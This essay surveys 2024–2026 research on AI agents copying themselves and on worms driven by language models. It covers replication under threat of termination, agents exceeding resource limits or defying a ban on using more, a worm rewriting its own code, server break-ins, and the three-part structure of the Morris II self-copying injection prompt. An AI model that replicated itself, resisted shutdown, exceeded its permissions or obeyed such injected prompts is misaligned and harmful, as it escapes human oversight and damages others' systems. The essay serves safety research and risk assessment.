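In a 2025 study, Pan and colleagues tested whether 32 models could copy themselves into a separate container, an isolated environment that behaves much like another machine. They told each agent to do so and gave it the container's address and login details. The agent had to log in, transfer its files, find and install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffolding. A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

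Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. Two of them, based on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in seven. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a fairly good personal computer, succeeded in three. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.69 between success and scores on a general test of ability.

This is good evidence that installing a copy did not require one of the most advanced models, even in 2025. But the researchers had made the job easier by putting the container on the same physical server and including scripts for starting the model in the agent's own folder. The agents did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) later removed part of this help by making agents break into the target machine.

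The Fudan researchers also reported copying "without explicit instructions". They showed an agent a file saying that a new version would replace it and that the old one would shut down permanently. They told it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation and preserve ongoing processes" during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. The instruction didn't mention copying, but copying is one way to keep a system running. In the 2024 study, an agent copied itself when someone tried to shut it down, but only because the researchers had inserted code that instructed it to replicate at that moment. These cases show that an agent can copy itself to carry out an instruction, but they are weak evidence that it would do so for reasons of its own.

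### Paying for copies and keeping them running

A virus runs on computers that other people pay for, but an agent that rents its machines has to earn the rent for every copy, and more than that to multiply. It also has to make copies faster than people remove them, so the epidemic threshold that Kephart and White applied to computer viruses applies to agents too.

Suppose each copy takes an average of a week to earn enough to set up another, and people find and remove copies after an average of five days. The population then shrinks. If copies last ten days instead, it grows at 1/7 − 1/10, or about 0.043 a day, and doubles every 16 days. The Slammer worm's published doubling time was about 8.5 seconds. The figures for the agents are invented, but they suggest that agents that pay for their own servers would give people far more time to respond than a fast worm did. Agents that took over machines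 would avoid the rent, but the owners would have a reason to remove them.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves during ordinary work. They ran each agent as an online service on a cluster, a group of machines that share work. They told it to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed, without mentioning replication. They recorded whether it made any copies and whether it made more than the task needed.

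Agents based on Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials. The Qwen agent made too many every time, and the Claude agent never did. More than half of the 21 models in the study had a marked tendency to make too many. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's earlier report on the same kind of test, attributes the copying to "autonomous intent". That seems too strong. Adding copies is the normal way to help an overloaded service, and an agent might add too many because it misjudges how many are needed.

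A variation of the test gives better evidence of the agents' inclination to copy themselves. In it, the researchers forbade the agents to use more of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying in nine trials in ten to two in ten. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, although it had never made too many in the original test. However, the researchers had deliberately given the agents conflicting requirements, so an agent that obeyed the ban might have had to let the service fail.

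The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a threat of termination. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service to save resources. The agent was told to "ensure your core service remains continuously available" and to take appropriate measures if the number of copies fell. Adding copies to the original group did not help for long, because the process kept removing them. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group elsewhere on the cluster.

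Of 21 model variants, 14 never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, at 70%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50%. Many agents made copies without solving the problem. The Qwen2.5-72B agent kept enlarging the original group while the process kept shrinking it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most excess copies but succeeded only 20% of the time. All these models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so models from late 2026 would probably do better.

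The instruction again explains much of the behaviour, since a human administrator given it might well do the same. The Shanghai tests also used a looser standard of replication than the Fudan study. The Claude and GPT agents could not have copied their weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so their copies still depended on those companies.

| What a copy needs | Pan and colleagues, main test of 2025 | Liu and colleagues, termination test |
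|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already in the agent's folder | Not copied for closed models |
| Computing power | A container, with login details from the researchers | The cluster where the agent was already running |
| Installation | By the agent, with the help of existing scripts | By the cluster's software, on the agent's command |
| Money | Not needed | Not needed |
| Persistence | Not tested | Against an automatic process, not people |

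None of these tests shows an agent trying to replicate without a reason in its instructions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI systems escape human control. For autonomous replication, they assessed the 2025 Fudan study and the original RepliBench study. They asked whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole ability, and produced results that would hold in the real world.

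Both studies were rated "reasonable" on the first question and "proceed with caution" on the other two. The Fudan study counted as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Under the review's rules, such a conflict makes the overall verdict "speculative". More generous ratings would have raised it to "weakly plausible", while stricter ones would not have changed it.

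The label is a little misleading, because the review also uses "speculative" for evidence of very low quality. Uuk and colleagues explain that they use it here because the two studies conflict, not because either is of poor quality. They describe the studies as complementary, since RepliBench tests many separate skills while the Fudan study tests a few of them in combination.

Most of the conflict disappears if the two studies answer different questions. An agent may be able to install itself on a machine someone gives it, as in the Fudan study, and still lack some of the skills needed to find, pay for and keep machines by itself. The studies do seem to disagree about installation, since AISI found it difficult for leading models but a 14-billion-parameter model managed it at Fudan. The scripts in the Fudan agents' folder may explain the difference. Timing also matters, because scores on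 RepliBench were rising quickly and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

Realism is harder to improve. The most convincing test would be to release a self-copying agent on the internet and see how long it lasted, but no responsible researcher would do that. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about the most dangerous properties may therefore never be very realistic. Such weak evidence doesn't show that the ability is absent.

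### Replication in safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they consider dangerous. In early 2025, Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's framework listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" among its critical risks, that Google DeepMind tested for what it called self-proliferation, and that Anthropic had adopted the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation from METR's work.

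The companies' tests broke replication into smaller tasks. OpenAI and DeepMind both asked their models to install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, rather than copy themselves. They reported that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could complete only a few of the main tasks. Pan and colleagues objected that installing a weaker model is less serious, because a full copy might be able to copy itself again. They also thought the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities, but could not check this because the companies had published too little about their scaffolding.

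At a 2024 summit in Seoul, government ministers named autonomous replication without human approval as one possible source of severe risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is broader. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess, and replication is one of several abilities that could contribute to that risk. Uuk and colleagues treat replication the same way.

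Whether an AI system has already crossed a "red line" depends on how the line is worded. Pan and colleagues quote a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and others that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The researchers had told the Fudan agents to replicate, so the agents had approval, but they copied themselves without assistance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed forbidding attempts at self-replication, whether or not they succeed, because an attempt reveals unacceptable intent. Copying itself on a researcher's orders reveals little about an agent's intent, so a test of Russell's rule would have to give the agent a task it could complete just as well without copying itself.

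## Experiments with worms driven by language models

The agents in the Fudan and Shanghai tests copied themselves onto machines that the researchers had opened to them, but a worm has to get in without permission. In 2024 Stav Cohen (not the Fred Cohen of the 1984 virus), Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi ran an early experiment in unauthorized spread between AI systems. They built Morris II, a piece of text that spread between AI email assistants without copying the models.

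### A prompt that copies itself

The assistants stored incoming messages. To write an email, an assistant looked up stored messages that seemed relevant and gave them to a language model along with the request. The model received all of this as text and could mistake part of a message for an instruction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the three parts of a Morris II prompt: wording that gives it priority over the model's other instructions, an instruction to repeat the whole prompt in the output, and a payload. If the assistant retrieved a message containing the prompt, the model copied the prompt into a new email, which the recipient's assistant then stored. A language model can both follow the text of an email as instructions and copy it, as von Neumann's machine does with its description, whereas Ray had assumed that emails were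 just data.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the prompt in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The payload added private information from the victim's mail to the outgoing message. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant infected another assistant. At that rate, the prompt would exceed the epidemic threshold if each infected assistant wrote more than five messages to vulnerable recipients before someone cleaned it.

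With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prompt copied itself and delivered its payload nearly every time over a chain of 20 steps. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate fell to 64%, consistent with a loss of about 2% at each step. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes another version that hid the prompt in an image, and reports that OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability. The experiment showed that such a prompt could spread, but it did not show that one was spreading through public email.

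Morris II resembles a virus more than a worm, because it does nothing until an assistant processes it. The language model served only as its host, whereas in the 2026 experiments the model planned the attacks.

### Breaking in and copying the weights

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Each server ran a website with one deliberate flaw that could let an agent find login details for the whole machine. A run succeeded if the installed model answered a request.

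The best-known result is a rise in success from 6% to 81% in less than a year. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. The 81% excludes four runs in which the model refused the task, and counting them as failures lowers it to 72.5%.

Neither model could copy its own weights, so both copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model the researchers had placed on the first machine. The results for each stage also show that the models did not improve at breaking in.

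| Share of runs that reached each stage, without refusals | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Weights copied | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Model started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Model answers requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Newer models were better at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting them running, which is ordinary technical work. The test could not have measured an improvement in hacking, because the oldest model already broke in every time.

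The open-weight models copied themselves in some runs. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre GPU, a graphics processor of the kind that runs most large models, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs and refused another 77.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. However, the researchers had given each machine the address of the next, so the agent did not have to search for targets. They thought the main difficulty outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with powerful enough GPUs.

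### A week on a test network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that finds its own targets. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. According to CleverHans, the Toronto lab's website, people had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to pose a serious threat. The researchers partly compensated for this weakness with scaffolding that divided the work into stages and gave the model relevant reference material at each one. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their queries to machines that had one, so the worm could run on a small device without installing the model there.

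The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In an average run it found 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

Guan and colleagues also wrote that the worm had exploited 73.8% of the network, and Fortune (2026) reported "nearly three-quarters". That percentage is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses found. Dividing 23.1 by the network's 33 machines gives 70%. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines.

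The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because the model had written faulty code. After a failure, other copies could try again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of four would succeed about 90% of the time, though some machines were much harder to attack than others.

Guan and colleagues also tested flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained. When given published information about these flaws during the run, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could therefore use attacks the model had not learned in training.

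Guan and colleagues described the worm as running on stolen computing power, but the main runs tested only part of this. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so all the copies used a shared pool. They acknowledged that this may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single captured GPU. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured GPU machine and started a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

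Even so, it took about five days to reach half the network. The number of copies grew roughly in a straight line at first, not exponentially. One reason may be that new copies added no computing power to the pool.

### Keeping the Toronto worm contained

The researchers had to rely on isolation to contain the Toronto worm. Ray's safeguard, a language that no real machine could run, would not have suited a worm that had to attack ordinary Windows and Linux systems.

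The researchers used four layers of containment. A filter blocked traffic leaving the virtual machines unless a rule allowed it. A local store of software packages imitated internet access. Other controls blocked connections from the laboratory's own servers, and a cryptographic check was meant to prevent the worm from starting by accident outside the test environment. A monitoring program restored any settings that changed.

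All four layers operated outside the virtual machines. This mattered because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack or installation failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself, and it might also have changed any safeguard within its reach. For the same reason, the researchers did not trust the worm's records and checked each machine independently.

Several layers of containment also protect against operator mistakes. In Anthropic's security tests, an internet connection went unnoticed, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, Axios reported. Guan and colleagues recommended that other experts review containment plans separately from the scientific results. They also withheld technical details and did not build in features for hiding the worm.

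### Household devices

Anthropic researchers asked whether an AI worm needs powerful computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models might be months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. In one test, a model with nine billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

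The researchers also split a version of Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

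The Toronto worm needed hundreds of responses from its model for each target. If a worm running on the television boxes needed 300 responses of 200 tokens each, it would spend nearly two days on one target. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double in days.

In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models, only the larger GLM-5.2 completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The machines accepted connections without a login, so the researchers treated the results as an upper limit. Saxton quotes their caveat: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

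Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to get into devices that require a login.

A slowly growing worm could still be hard to stop, because it would have no central server to switch off. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Each copy then produces about 0.23 new ones a day (ln 2 / 3). To bring the worm below the epidemic threshold, people would have to remove copies in less than 4.3 days on average. Many owners would not notice within four days that their television box was infected.

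### Attacks chosen for each target

Earlier worms could attack only in the ways their creators had planned. Some, like the Morris worm, had several methods, but administrators could stop them by fixing a short list of flaws. An AI worm can examine a machine, choose an attack and try another if the first fails.

Suppose a network has 100 vulnerable machines and ten flaws, each affecting a different group of ten machines. A worm written for one flaw can infect ten machines, and one patch stops it. A worm that can exploit all ten flaws still has 90 targets after the same patch. Some weaknesses have no patch. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* gives weak passwords and careless configuration as examples.

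Variety among computer systems, which helped protect the internet in 1988, also offers less protection against worms driven by language models. The Toronto network mixed many versions of Linux and Windows, and the worm spread through most of it.

In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, says that AI can also help defenders repair the weaknesses it finds. Repairs take longer than discovery, though, because an organisation has to test a patch and install it on every machine.

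### Objections from other experts

All three groups used easy targets. Palisade's servers had a single simple flaw and no defences. On the Toronto network, every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran antivirus software, and any machine could reach any other. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm spent the same time on every machine, it would take about ten times as long to find each victim. So the experiments do not show how fast such worms would spread through a real company.

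Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's household test. Nolan quotes him as saying it was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the targets needed no login. The missing login is a serious limitation. The instructions matter less, because criminals would also tell a worm to spread. They matter mainly to the separate question of whether an agent would replicate without being told to.

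Other experts doubted that anyone could move such large files unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet described Palisade's agent as "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, told the same outlet that copying a full language model was not like copying a small worm, and that the most powerful models needed too many resources to do it.

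File size is a strong objection to a worm that carries a very large model to every machine. It is weaker against the Toronto design, in which most copies could use a model running on another machine. But those copies would have to keep contacting that machine, which would give defenders other traffic to look for.

The worms' behaviour might also reveal them. An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) said that "they do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences". The Toronto worm left consistent traces, partly because its creators had not tried to hide it, whereas a criminal probably would.

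For these reasons, practitioners interviewed for TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* expected attackers to use AI first for parts of an attack, such as choosing targets or writing fraudulent emails. Consistent with this, Google's analysts observed in late 2026 that most attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws faster.

### Compared with the worm of 1988

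| | Morris worm | Palisade's agents | Toronto worm | Anthropic's household tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a new machine receives | A 99-line starter program, then the main program | About 119 GB for the larger Qwen model | The worm's code, plus the model if there is a GPU | A small model |
| Speed | Second machine within about two minutes | 30 to 60 minutes per copy | About five days to reach half of 33 machines | Estimated doubling time of days |
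| Choice of attack | Fixed in advance | Chosen by the model | Chosen by the model | Hardly tested, since targets needed no login |

The AI worms are much larger and slower than the Morris worm, but they can attack a wider range of targets. Their slowness would give administrators more time to respond, if they noticed the worm. Palisade's researchers cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, twice as long as the Toronto worm took to reach half its network. Faster chips and smaller models would make such worms spread faster.

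### Evolving or reasoning

The Toronto worm chose a different attack for each machine, but this was not evolution, because its language model's weights stayed the same even after a successful attack. It could adapt within one attempt, without less successful copies having to die out first.

The worms passed some of what they learned to later copies. New copies of the Toronto worm received a list of remaining targets, and all copies shared the passwords they found. In Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for their successors. Nolan reports that the success rate for setting up a model was 45% in the first generation and as high as 84% in later ones.

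Those notes are close to the Lamarckian inheritance that Farmer and Belin expected from artificial organisms. They could also allow natural selection, if copies with better notes made more copies and those notes became more common. But success would also rise without selection if every copy added useful advice. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare how many descendants copies with different notes produced. The Toronto worm's changes to its own code would need the same test, over many more than seven generations.

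Spafford thought that a virus able to evolve by itself would be too large to spread. AI worms are very large and have spread on test networks, but most of each worm is a trained model that is the same in every copy. If defenders found a reliable way to mislead that model, it should work against every copy until someone released a worm with a different model, just as the repairs of 1988 worked at every site.
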